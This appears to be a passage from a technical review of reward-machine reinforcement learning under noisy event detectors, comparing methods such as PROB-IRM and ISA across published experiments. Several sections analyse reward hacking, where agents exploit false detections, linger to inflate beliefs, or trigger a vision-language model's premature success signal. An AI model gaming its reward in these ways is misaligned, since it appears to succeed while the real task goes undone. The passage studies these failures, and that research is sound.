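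PROB-IRM relearns when its average error across episodes exceeds 0.6, rather than after a single conflict. At the end of each episode, it computes the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that its belief gave to the actual outcome (goal, dead end or incomplete). The threshold therefore corresponds to a typical probability of about 55%. In the example above, at a posterior of 0.8, a correct delivery has an error of 0.22 and a false one 1.61. The average over all episodes is about 0.29, so PROB-IRM would keep the correct machine.

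Parac and colleagues' method waits for a minimum number of episodes between relearnings and adopts a new machine only if ILASP scores it better than the current one. When they varied this minimum from 0 to 2 on CoffeeMail, performance changed little, even though a minimum of 0 means relearning at every iteration. They credit the score check, which prevents unnecessary replacements. The same check wouldn't protect an exact-consistency learner, because one false counterexample gives its current machine an infinite score, the worst possible, and any machine that fits the new trace then counts as an improvement.

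Restarting the policy can also harm a learner that tolerates noise. The 2024 version of PROB-IRM by Parać and colleagues discarded the policy each time it relearned the reward machine, and its performance on CoffeeMail dropped when it relearned late in training. In the 2026 version, learning the reward machine once was enough on the Coffee task at every noise level.

### The four-way comparison

Parac and colleagues compared four agents, all trained with proximal policy optimization, a common method that improves a neural-network policy in small steps.

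| Agent | Source of the machine | What the policy receives besides its observation |
|---|---|---|
| PROB-IRM | Learned, may leave examples unexplained | Machine-state belief |
| ISA | Learned, must explain every example | One machine state, computed from raw detector output |
| Handcrafted machine | Written by the researchers | Machine-state belief |
| Recurrent policy | None | Noisy labels, with a network that has its own memory |

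The researchers intended the handcrafted machine as an upper bound for PROB-IRM. They used the recurrent policy to test whether an agent needs a machine at all, since the policy's network could in principle remember that the agent has collected the coffee.

The agents attempted three OfficeWorld tasks and three WaterWorld tasks, with sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, which are best read as sensor posteriors. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy, such as coffee in the Coffee task or A in VisitABCD. The exception was CoffeeMail, which has no fixed first event, so both its coffee and mail detectors were noisy. All other detectors were perfect.

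For OfficeWorld, the researchers ran each experiment on five sets of ten random maps, with random positions for the agent and the objects. For WaterWorld, they used five random seeds for the balls' starting positions and velocities. They chose the training settings by a random search on the Coffee task and kept them for every task. They measured the agent's total reward per episode, excluding the shaping rewards, and averaged it over the runs. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for reaching a dead end, and 0 for an incomplete episode.

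The paper presents the returns as learning curves, without a table of final values. Parac and colleagues describe the results as follows:

| Task | PROB-IRM | ISA, perfect sensors | ISA, noisy sensors | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Solves it at every level | Does well | Much worse | Never reaches the goal consistently |
| CoffeeMail | Close to the handcrafted machine at every level | Does well | Worse than on Coffee | Fails |
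| VisitABCD | Solves it at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Does well | Does not converge | Fails at every level |
| RGB | Solves it at every level | Does well | Much worse | Learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | Matches the handcrafted machine | Does well | Worse | Slower, but solves it |
| RGBC | Solves it at every level | Fails | Fails | Makes no progress |

Noise in just one or two detectors lowered ISA's returns on the five tasks it handled well with perfect sensors. RGBC provides little evidence about the effect of noise, because ISA timed out on it even with perfect sensors.

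The clearest failure was on VisitABCD, where ISA didn't converge at either noise level even though only the detector for the first of the four locations was noisy. Parac and colleagues conclude that accounting for noise matters more as tasks become more complex. The three OfficeWorld tasks fit this pattern, but the solver also needs more time for longer tasks, so some of the decline could come from searches that timed out.

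The recurrent policy failed on the OfficeWorld tasks even with perfect sensors, so noise can't be the main reason. Its results show the value of having a machine, but they don't help explain what went wrong with ISA.

PROB-IRM usually ended up performing about as well as the agent given a handcrafted machine, but it took longer because it first had to learn its own. Noise lengthened this delay on Coffee. With only five repetitions, one difficult seed lowered PROB-IRM's average on VisitABCD at 0.8. ISA's failure to converge is a large enough difference that it is unlikely to depend on one seed, but five repetitions give little basis for ranking agents with similar curves.

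### Exact fitting or raw detector output

PROB-IRM comes closest to testing whether exact consistency causes ISA's losses. Both use ILASP and almost the same encoding, but PROB-IRM's finite penalties let it leave corrupt traces unexplained. Parac and colleagues note that an infinite total penalty would turn it back into ISA. With finite penalties, however, the researchers had to tune the total penalty and give up ISA's convergence guarantee, since a later machine may fail to explain a trace that an earlier one explained. The learner could therefore switch endlessly between two incomplete machines, as described earlier, but the switches would become much rarer because the tenth machine needs 7 new traces and the hundredth needs about 500 million.

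Several differences besides the penalties could each account for part of PROB-IRM's advantage over ISA. PROB-IRM maintains a belief over machine states, while ISA treats every detector firing as true. PROB-IRM also samples ten versions of each trace according to the event probabilities, gives rare types of trace more weight, and has its own rule for when to relearn. Finally, it generates examples from its previous machine to preserve valid but rare behaviour. On RGBC at 80% confidence, these examples made it learn substantially faster.

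The most important missing test would have ISA learn a machine that fits the raw labels exactly, as before, but give its policy a belief over the machine's states. If the policy's returns still stayed low, tracking the machine's state could not be the main problem.

The threshold test on Coffee, mentioned earlier, fills another gap. PROB-IRM ran without a belief, and at a threshold of 0.7 it counted every firing as real, so it was in effect using raw detector output, as ISA does. It still performed well, even though the coffee, office and decoration detectors were all noisy.

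| | Policy uses a belief | Policy uses raw detector output |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted machine | Does well in the main comparison | Not tested |
| Machine learned with finite penalties | Close to the handcrafted machine on most tasks | Does well on Coffee |
| Machine learned by exact fitting | Not tested | Much worse with noise |

The right-hand column suggests that raw detector output alone does not explain ISA's poor results on Coffee. The learner or its relearning rule probably matters more. But this evidence comes from one task, and Parac and colleagues did not run ISA with all three detectors noisy. A belief could matter more on longer tasks.

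### An exact learner with labels that stay wrong

Verginis and colleagues compared two versions of an exact-consistency learner that differed only in how they obtained their labels. They divided 75 house floor plans into grid cells, each labelled with its room type. The agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. One version used sensor readings to revise its label estimates, while the baseline kept its initial random estimates.

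Both versions could use up to four machine states and 500,000 training steps. The version with updates ran five times on each plan with each of four simulated sensors. Two of the sensors used a neural network trained on other floor plans, and the other two had randomly chosen accuracies. Every 100 steps, the researchers checked whether the agent could earn the reward.

| Share of runs earning the reward | Steps needed with label updates | Steps needed without updates |
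|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 9,900 to 22,700 | 35,000 |
| Half | 40,100 to 48,900 | 189,900 |
| Three quarters | 95,800 to 109,600 | 500,000 (the training limit) |

The baseline needed about four to five times as many steps for half of its runs to succeed. These figures flatter it, because they leave out the 12 plans on which inference took too long. The version with updates inferred a machine on all 75. (The paper reports 290 baseline runs, although five runs on each of the remaining 63 plans would make 315.)

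The gap widened on a harder task, in which the agent had to reach the kitchen while avoiding the bathroom, then reach the bathroom while avoiding the bedroom. Verginis and colleagues ran this task five times on each of seven plans. With updates, half of the runs had succeeded by 122,200 to 146,700 steps, depending on the sensor. Without updates, the program never inferred a machine.

These failures must come mainly from learning the machine, since errors in tracking its state can't easily explain them. In the baseline, a wrongly labelled cell has the same wrong label on every visit, both in the traces and while the agent acts. If the learner finds a machine that gives the right rewards with these labels, the agent can follow it without losing track of its state. But such a machine may not exist, may need more than four states or may take too long to find.

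However, the labels in this baseline were probably much less accurate than those of a working detector. If the random starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about half of all labels would be wrong. An exact-consistency learner struggles under these conditions, but the experiment doesn't measure the effect of a few errors.

With updates, even poor sensors did little harm, because the agent received a new reading for every cell at each step and could combine the readings. In simulations, its estimates settled after about 500 updates. Verginis and colleagues tested an OfficeWorld task that required getting coffee, then getting mail, then going to the office. Half of the ten runs succeeded after 776,000 steps with a perfect sensor, and after 737,600 with one whose readings were only weakly related to the truth. With a sensor that was always wrong, it also took 776,000 steps,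 because the program reversed the sensor's readings.

Each major change in the estimates made the program discard its machine, traces and policy. In the OfficeWorld runs, this happened between one and five times on average, within the first few episodes, when the agent had learned little. A false counterexample, however, can make a learner discard its policy after hundreds of thousands of steps.

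### A correct machine with faulty detectors

Measuring tracking errors alone requires a correct machine and noisy labels. In *Reward Machines*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, Erdelez ran such a test with handcrafted machines at ten noise levels from 0% to 90%. The test used OfficeWorld and a new grid called Mordor, with 60 runs of 100,000 steps for each setting.

The noise affected only cells where an event occurred, so empty cells never produced false events. At the 10% level, the program replaced one event in ten with an event chosen at random from OfficeWorld's eight. Because the random event could be the original one, 8.75% of event readings were wrong.

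Erdelez tested three algorithms, each with and without reward shaping. The first was ordinary Q-learning with the machine state as an extra input. The second also used each step to update the values for every other machine state, and the third learned a separate policy for each subtask. On the OfficeWorld task of collecting coffee and mail and then going to the office, all of them got gradually worse as noise increased, and ordinary Q-learning declined most steeply.

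Performance fell much more sharply on the hardest Mordor task. The agent had to collect a ring and a key, destroy the ring in a volcano, free a companion and leave, all without meeting an orc. The correct machine has 13 states. Ordinary Q-learning barely learned this task even without noise. The other algorithms declined steeply at 10% noise, and the subtask method with reward shaping lost about 0.7, where an optimal policy scores 1.

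Misreadings along a well-learned route would cause a smaller loss than this. With six possible events and 10% noise, a required event has a 1.7% chance of being read as an orc, which ends the episode. Over the five required events, this would end about 8% of episodes. Most other misreadings would, at worst, make the agent repeat a visit. By this estimate, which is not in the thesis, most of the loss came from slower or poorer learning within the 100,000 steps. Tracking errors can therefore harm a policy during training as well as when the agent uses it.

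The scores in the thesis may include some false successes because the agents received their rewards from the machine, which read the noisy labels. After Erdelez updated the original software, the scores without noise on the combined OfficeWorld tasks were about 0.2 higher than in the earlier study and exceeded the supposed maximum of 1. Comparisons between noise levels are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

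Parac and colleagues also tested tracking with a correct machine. When they replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers on the Coffee task, the agent with the handcrafted machine settled below optimal performance, even though it used a belief. PROB-IRM, which had to learn its machine, did only slightly worse, so learning the machine added little to the harm from faulty detectors on this task.

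Neither test measures how much tracking errors reduce ISA's performance in the main comparison, where most detector errors were false alarms on ordinary cells. As a rough estimate from the earlier calculation, ISA with the correct Coffee machine and a trained policy would lose about 5% of deliveries to false alarms at a posterior of 0.8. On VisitABCD, it would also lose about 5% if the agent needed 20 steps to reach A. These losses are too small to explain why ISA failed to converge, so the main cause is probably the learned machines, the repeated restarts or failed searches.

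This estimate depends on the derived error rates and assumes that the agent already has a good policy. If the coffee detector were wrong on 20% of all steps, it would raise a false alarm before the agent reached the coffee in 89% of episodes, and tracking errors alone could ruin performance. An untrained agent also wanders much longer, so it would encounter more false alarms while learning, even at the lower error rates.

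## Whether agents exploit false detections

A false alarm can cause an agent to walk to the office without coffee, which is a mistake. The agent exploits the error if it learns to visit a cell where the detector falsely reports coffee, because the visit leads to reward. Which of the two can happen depends mainly on where the reward comes from.

### Who pays the reward

If the environment rewards the true event, a delivery without coffee gets a reward of 0 regardless of the labels, and the false detection only wastes the agent's time. If the reward machine instead bases the reward on the detector's output, the same delivery gets a reward of 1, and training reinforces the behaviour that led to it.

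JIRP mostly belongs to the first case. It uses the machine's predicted rewards only for the tables of states that the agent isn't in, but a false alarm can still raise the values in those tables. Suppose the agent is in u0 and the office detector fires in an empty corridor. The real reward is 0, but the table for u1 records that the same move would have given a reward of 1 with coffee. On a later trip with coffee, the agent may try the corridor. If the alarm was random, nothing happens there and the new update corrects the table. If the detector always misreads that cell, the machine predicts 1, the environment gives 0, and the trace becomes a counterexample.

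PROB-IRM belongs to the second case. Parac and colleagues train its policy on the machine's reward, weighted by the machine-state belief. With rewards of 1 for success and −1 for a dead end, they show that the reward at each step is

r = [b′(accept) − b(accept)] − [b′(reject) − b(reject)]

where b is the belief before the step and b′ the belief after it. Added up over an episode without discounting, these rewards equal the final belief in success minus the final belief in failure. Completing the task is one way to raise that total, and a false detection is another.

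Whether an ISA agent exploits false detections depends on the implementation. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define ISA's subgoal automaton without reward values, so a program can either pass on the environment's reward or give a reward of 1 for reaching the accepting state. Parac and colleagues don't state which reward their ISA agent trained on.

The paper also doesn't specify whether its learning curves, which plot the undiscounted return without the shaping rewards, show reward from the environment or from the machine. An agent that exploited false detections would score low on the environment's reward and high on the machine's. ISA's returns were low under noise, so if the curves show the machine's reward, its agents found little false reward to collect. If they show the environment's reward, the agents could still have collected a lot of it.

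### What waiting for a false alarm is worth

We can estimate the size of the incentive for a machine that gives reward based on raw detector output, using derived rather than measured figures. Suppose the agent has the correct Coffee machine, and the coffee and office detectors each raise false alarms at random on 0.21% of steps. For coffee, this is the rate derived earlier for a sensor posterior of 0.9. For the office, which occupies only one cell, it corresponds to a posterior of about 0.82.

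An agent that idles on an empty cell earns a reward if a false coffee alarm occurs and a false office alarm follows, in the same step or later. With error rate e and T steps, the probability is

P = 1 − (1 − e)^T × (1 + eT)

The subtracted term covers episodes with no coffee alarm or with no office alarm after the first coffee alarm. For 500 steps, P is about 28%.

Without discounting, idling would earn 0.28 per episode, compared with 1 for a real delivery. But Parac and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, and the two false alarms take about 950 steps to occur on average. Discounting therefore reduces the value of idling to about 0.03, while a real delivery that takes 20 steps is still worth 0.99^20, or about 0.82.

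| False alarms per step, each detector | Idle episodes that earn a reward | Discounted value of idling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 28% | 0.03 |
| 0.47% | 68% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 96% | 0.25 |

In the main experiments, the office detector was perfect, so the agent had to visit the real office to earn anything. The only way left to exploit false detections would be to wait next to the office for a false coffee detection and then step in. If the coffee machine is ten steps away, actually going there and back takes 20 steps. Waiting would do as well only if false coffee detections occurred on about 4.5% of steps, more than 20 times the rate of 0.21%.

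A trained agent therefore has little reason to wait for random errors. An untrained agent rarely completes the task, so false rewards could outnumber real ones early in training. These rewards can occur anywhere, so they don't draw the agent to a particular place, but they do favour longer episodes because each extra step is another chance of a false detection.

Noise in the decoration detector would reverse that small incentive. With six decorations on the grid, a posterior of 0.9 corresponds to false alarms on about 0.65% of steps, three times the rate assumed for the other two detectors. Each false alarm sends the machine to the rejecting state, with a penalty of 1. Only about 6% of idle episodes would then end in false success, and most of the others would end in false failure.

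### Errors that recur in the same place

If a detector always misreads the same cell, an agent can exploit the error by seeking out that cell. Suppose the coffee detector always fires in an empty cell two steps from the start, and the office is ten steps further on. The false route takes 12 steps and is worth 0.89 under the machine's reward, compared with 0.82 for the genuine 20-step route. A policy that maximises this reward should take the false route. It should do so even if the false route saved only one step, since a 19-step route is worth 0.83.

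An agent can exploit a cell that produces false detections even if it doesn't produce one on every visit. If the cell produces one half the time and each attempt is independent, the agent needs two attempts on average, far fewer than it would need at a cell with an error rate of 0.21%.

The classifier test by Parac and colleagues probably contained errors of this kind. Exploitation could have contributed to the suboptimal returns, but so could ordinary mistakes in tracking the reward machine's state. The researchers report the returns but not the routes the agents took, so we can't tell which explanation is right or whether both are.

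### Why an exploit triggers relearning

An exact-consistency learner is partly protected against exploitation because it still receives the true outcome of each episode. If the machine accepts a delivery without coffee, the environment reports the episode as incomplete, and the trace becomes a counterexample. The original ISA checks for counterexamples after every step, so an exploit would work once before ISA relearned the machine and discarded the policy's tables. In the batched version that Parac and colleagues ran, the same exploit could work many times before the next check.

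This protection also applies to mistakes in the machine. In the earlier example where mail briefly counted as coffee, an agent that got its reward from the machine could earn it by delivering mail. The first such delivery would give the learner a correctly labelled trace that ruled out the shortcut.

With a false coffee cell, however, relearning may not repair the machine. The false route produces the labels {coffee}, {office} without a delivery, which contradicts any correctly labelled delivery in the sample, so no machine fits both traces. The program by Verginis and colleagues keeps its last valid machine when a search exceeds the state limit. A program that did this and also trained on the machine's reward would leave the exploit in place.

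PROB-IRM is less sensitive to occasional false successes because it relearns only when its average error exceeds 0.6. In the idling example, about 28% of episodes would end in false success. Each of those episodes would have an error of roughly 1.3 to 1.7, depending on how many coffee alarms came first. The average over all episodes would therefore be about 0.4, and PROB-IRM would keep its machine. If the agent took a false route in every episode, with the same posteriors, the average would exceed 1.3 and trigger relearning.

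### Digging for fool's gold

The clearest observations of agents drawn to false detections come from the gold-digging task mentioned earlier, which uses a handcrafted machine. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in which delivering gold to the depot gave a reward of 1, while visiting the depot without gold ended the episode and gave no reward. Each move carried a penalty of 0.05, but digging had no penalty. The agent couldn't see whether it had found gold and relied on a map of the probability that each square contained it.

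The experiment used two kinds of map error. One was spread fairly evenly over the squares, and the other falsely marked one worthless square as possibly containing gold. The map's probabilities changed linearly from their correct values at error level 0 to the full error at level 1. Each method ran eight times at each setting.

| Method | How it estimates whether the agent has gold | Return |
|---|---|---|
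| Thresholding | Counts a dig as gold if the probability is at least 50% | Good with small errors, but fails once any square is on the wrong side of 50% |
| Independent belief updating | Treats every dig as new evidence | Poor overall |
| Belief updating with linked digs | Ignores repeated digs in the same square | Much less sensitive to errors |

All the methods were near-optimal with a correct map. Li and colleagues present the final returns only as graphs. Thresholding fails suddenly because it ignores an error until the square's probability crosses 50%. For example, if a worthless square has a probability of 0.6 at the full error level, it crosses 50% at a level of 0.83.

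*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, the 2024 follow-up, describes the agents' behaviour in more detail, on a grid that now had four squares of gold and two of iron pyrite, or fool's gold. The map gave one pyrite square a 0.6 probability of gold. The thresholding agent typically dug at this nearby square and went straight to the depot. The agent with independent updating dug repeatedly in the same squares. If a square has a 0.3 probability of gold, a second dig raises this agent's belief that it has gold to 0.51 and a seventh raises it to 0.92, even though digging again can't produce gold if the first dig didn't. The agent that ignored repeated digs mined several different squares before heading for the depot.

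According to the 2022 paper, independent updating "usually exploited errors" by digging in the same square. But in both papers the agents trained on the true reward, so fool's gold never earned them anything, even though they sought out the error.

A likely explanation is that the policy can't distinguish real gold from a false belief in gold. The estimated state "has gold" gets a high value because it often leads to a reward after a real find. Digging up pyrite puts the agent in the same estimated state, so that action appears valuable too. Digging again also has little downside, since it only takes time, while moving to another square reduces the reward. The 2024 agents received a record of which squares they had mined, but their simple linear value estimates may not have made full use of it.

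These results therefore show that the agents were systematically misled, but not that they gained reward from false detections. If the machine had given rewards based on its own estimates, the trip with fool's gold would have earned a reward, and the same behaviour would have been exploitation in the full sense.

Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in two other tasks. In Traffic Light, the agent must collect a package and return home without crossing a red light, which it can't see when driving in reverse. The light is red less than half the time, so a thresholding agent always assumes it hasn't broken the rule. In the 2024 experiments, it often reversed through red lights, even though the environment later penalised it for doing so.

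In Kitchen, the agent must make sure that three chores are done. Each has a one-in-three chance of being done at the start, but the agent can't check from outside the room. Independent updating treats each step outside as a new chance for each chore to be done. If the chores are independent, the true probability that all three are done is about 4%, but after ten steps the estimate is about 95%. The agent wandered outside and left the chores undone.

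Independent updating still solved Traffic Light because it accounted for the risk of reversing. Thresholding solved Kitchen because it treated every chore as unfinished. This was often wrong, but it led the agent to enter the room and look.

The 2022 paper also introduced a recurrent estimator, a neural network that predicts the machine's state from the whole history. Training it requires the true machine states, which may not be available in a noisy deployment. On Traffic Light and Kitchen, it performed about as well as an agent that knew the true state, but the researchers didn't test it on mining. The corresponding method in the 2024 mining test was a hand-coded rule that ignored repeated digs, so neither paper shows how the network would handle fool's gold.

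### Raising the belief by standing still

PROB-IRM combines independent updating with a reward that comes from the reward machine. In the earlier example from Parac and colleagues, an agent that stays on a coffee machine's cell for three firings raises its belief that it has coffee from 0.65 to 0.96. With a perfect office detector, the later delivery would earn a reward of 0.65 after one firing and 0.96 after three. The two extra steps reduce the discounted value by only 2% but raise the reward by 47%. By this calculation, an agent at a cell that keeps firing should stay for three extra readings.

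This behaviour is mostly harmless when errors are random. A false alarm rarely repeats, so waiting tends to raise the belief only at a real coffee machine. If the detector always misreads an empty cell as a coffee machine, waiting there raises the belief just as quickly, and the false detection becomes worth almost as much to the policy as real coffee.

The Coffee machine has no edge from u1 back to u0, because an agent that has collected coffee keeps it. A false detection can therefore raise the belief that the agent has coffee, but that belief can't return to u0, even if the agent stays on the cell and the detector never fires again.

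In this task, reward shaping does not directly reward the agent for believing it has coffee. The machine has an edge from u0 to the accepting state, so u0 and u1 both count as one edge away from success. In longer tasks, shaping can immediately reward a false detection that moves the belief closer to the accepting state. In theory, this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but it can still affect what the agent tries during training.

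Parac and colleagues found little practical effect from overestimated beliefs, but they don't report how often agents lingered on a cell.

### False completion with a correct machine

In another test on the Coffee task, Parac and colleagues made the coffee, office and decoration detectors all noisy. PROB-IRM's learned machine then outperformed the handcrafted one, which they had intended as an upper bound.

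According to the PROB-IRM paper, noise in both the coffee and office detectors lets the handcrafted reward machine's belief drift towards the accepting state. PROB-IRM's pseudocode ends an episode when the combined belief in success and failure reaches 0.5, so this drift can end an episode before the agent has delivered anything. The learned machine accumulated belief in the accepting state more slowly, so fewer episodes ended falsely and the policy was easier to train.

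Most of the drift probably comes from false alarms rather than silent steps. With the 99% detectors in the paper's worked example, 500 silent steps raise the belief in success to only about 0.2%. At a posterior of 0.8 for each alarm, one false coffee alarm followed by one false office alarm raises it to 64%, enough to end the episode. By the error rates derived earlier, if the decoration detector were perfect, this would happen in nearly half of 500-step episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching any real object.

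False decoration alarms may explain part of the difference too, although Parac and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. At a posterior of 0.8, the derived false alarm rate is about 1.4% per step, so about a quarter of 20-step deliveries would have at least one. The handcrafted machine would treat each false alarm as a probable failure.

Neither explanation requires the agent to seek out false completions. False completions can end its episodes whatever it does. The learned machine's better performance shows that a machine with the right rules for perfect labels isn't always the best one for noisy labels.

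### Learned detectors that pay the agent

There is direct evidence from robotics of exploitation when a learned detector supplies the reward. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm on an assembly task. The only reward came from a vision-language model, which reads images and text and judged whether the task was complete. Over five runs, this reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

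The model often signaled success too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the object. Such errors depend on what the camera shows, so a policy can learn to reproduce them, much as it can learn to visit a misread cell. This case involves a single "task complete" detector and no reward machine, but it confirms that agents can learn to trigger false detections when detections earn reward.

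Gumbsch and colleagues reduced the problem by rewriting the model's instructions before training. They tested each version on a few demonstrations and weighted avoiding false alarms 100 times as heavily as detecting real successes. Policies trained with the improved instructions performed better across their tasks. This weighting can favor a detector that never reports success, since it raises no false alarms, so they repeated the search for instructions from several starting points.

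*RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of similar errors from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. The model gave full marks when a robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only two out of five when a robot had opened a drawer. The paper warns that rewarding failures can reinforce the wrong behaviour. The examples do not show that a policy learned to seek these errors.

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to produce the labels that a given reward machine uses to reward the agent. The true labels stay hidden, so the agent could exploit the classifier's errors. They still report that their agents outperformed the alternatives when judged by the true labels, so these errors did not prevent useful learning. The 2024 paper on noisy reward machines also tested GPT-4o as a labeller for Traffic Light. GPT-4o was nearly as accurate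 as a custom-trained model on recorded episodes, but the researchers didn't train a policy against its labels.

People can also cause label errors deliberately. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies how such tampering can degrade trained agents.

No study found measures whether agents exploit false detections when an exact-consistency learner has learned the reward machine. A direct test would train such a learner in an environment where one cell always triggers a false coffee detection, then compare agents rewarded by the learned machine with agents rewarded by the environment. It would need to record both rewards separately and count visits to the false cell, including those just before each relearning, because a counterexample may end the exploit before it affects the average return.
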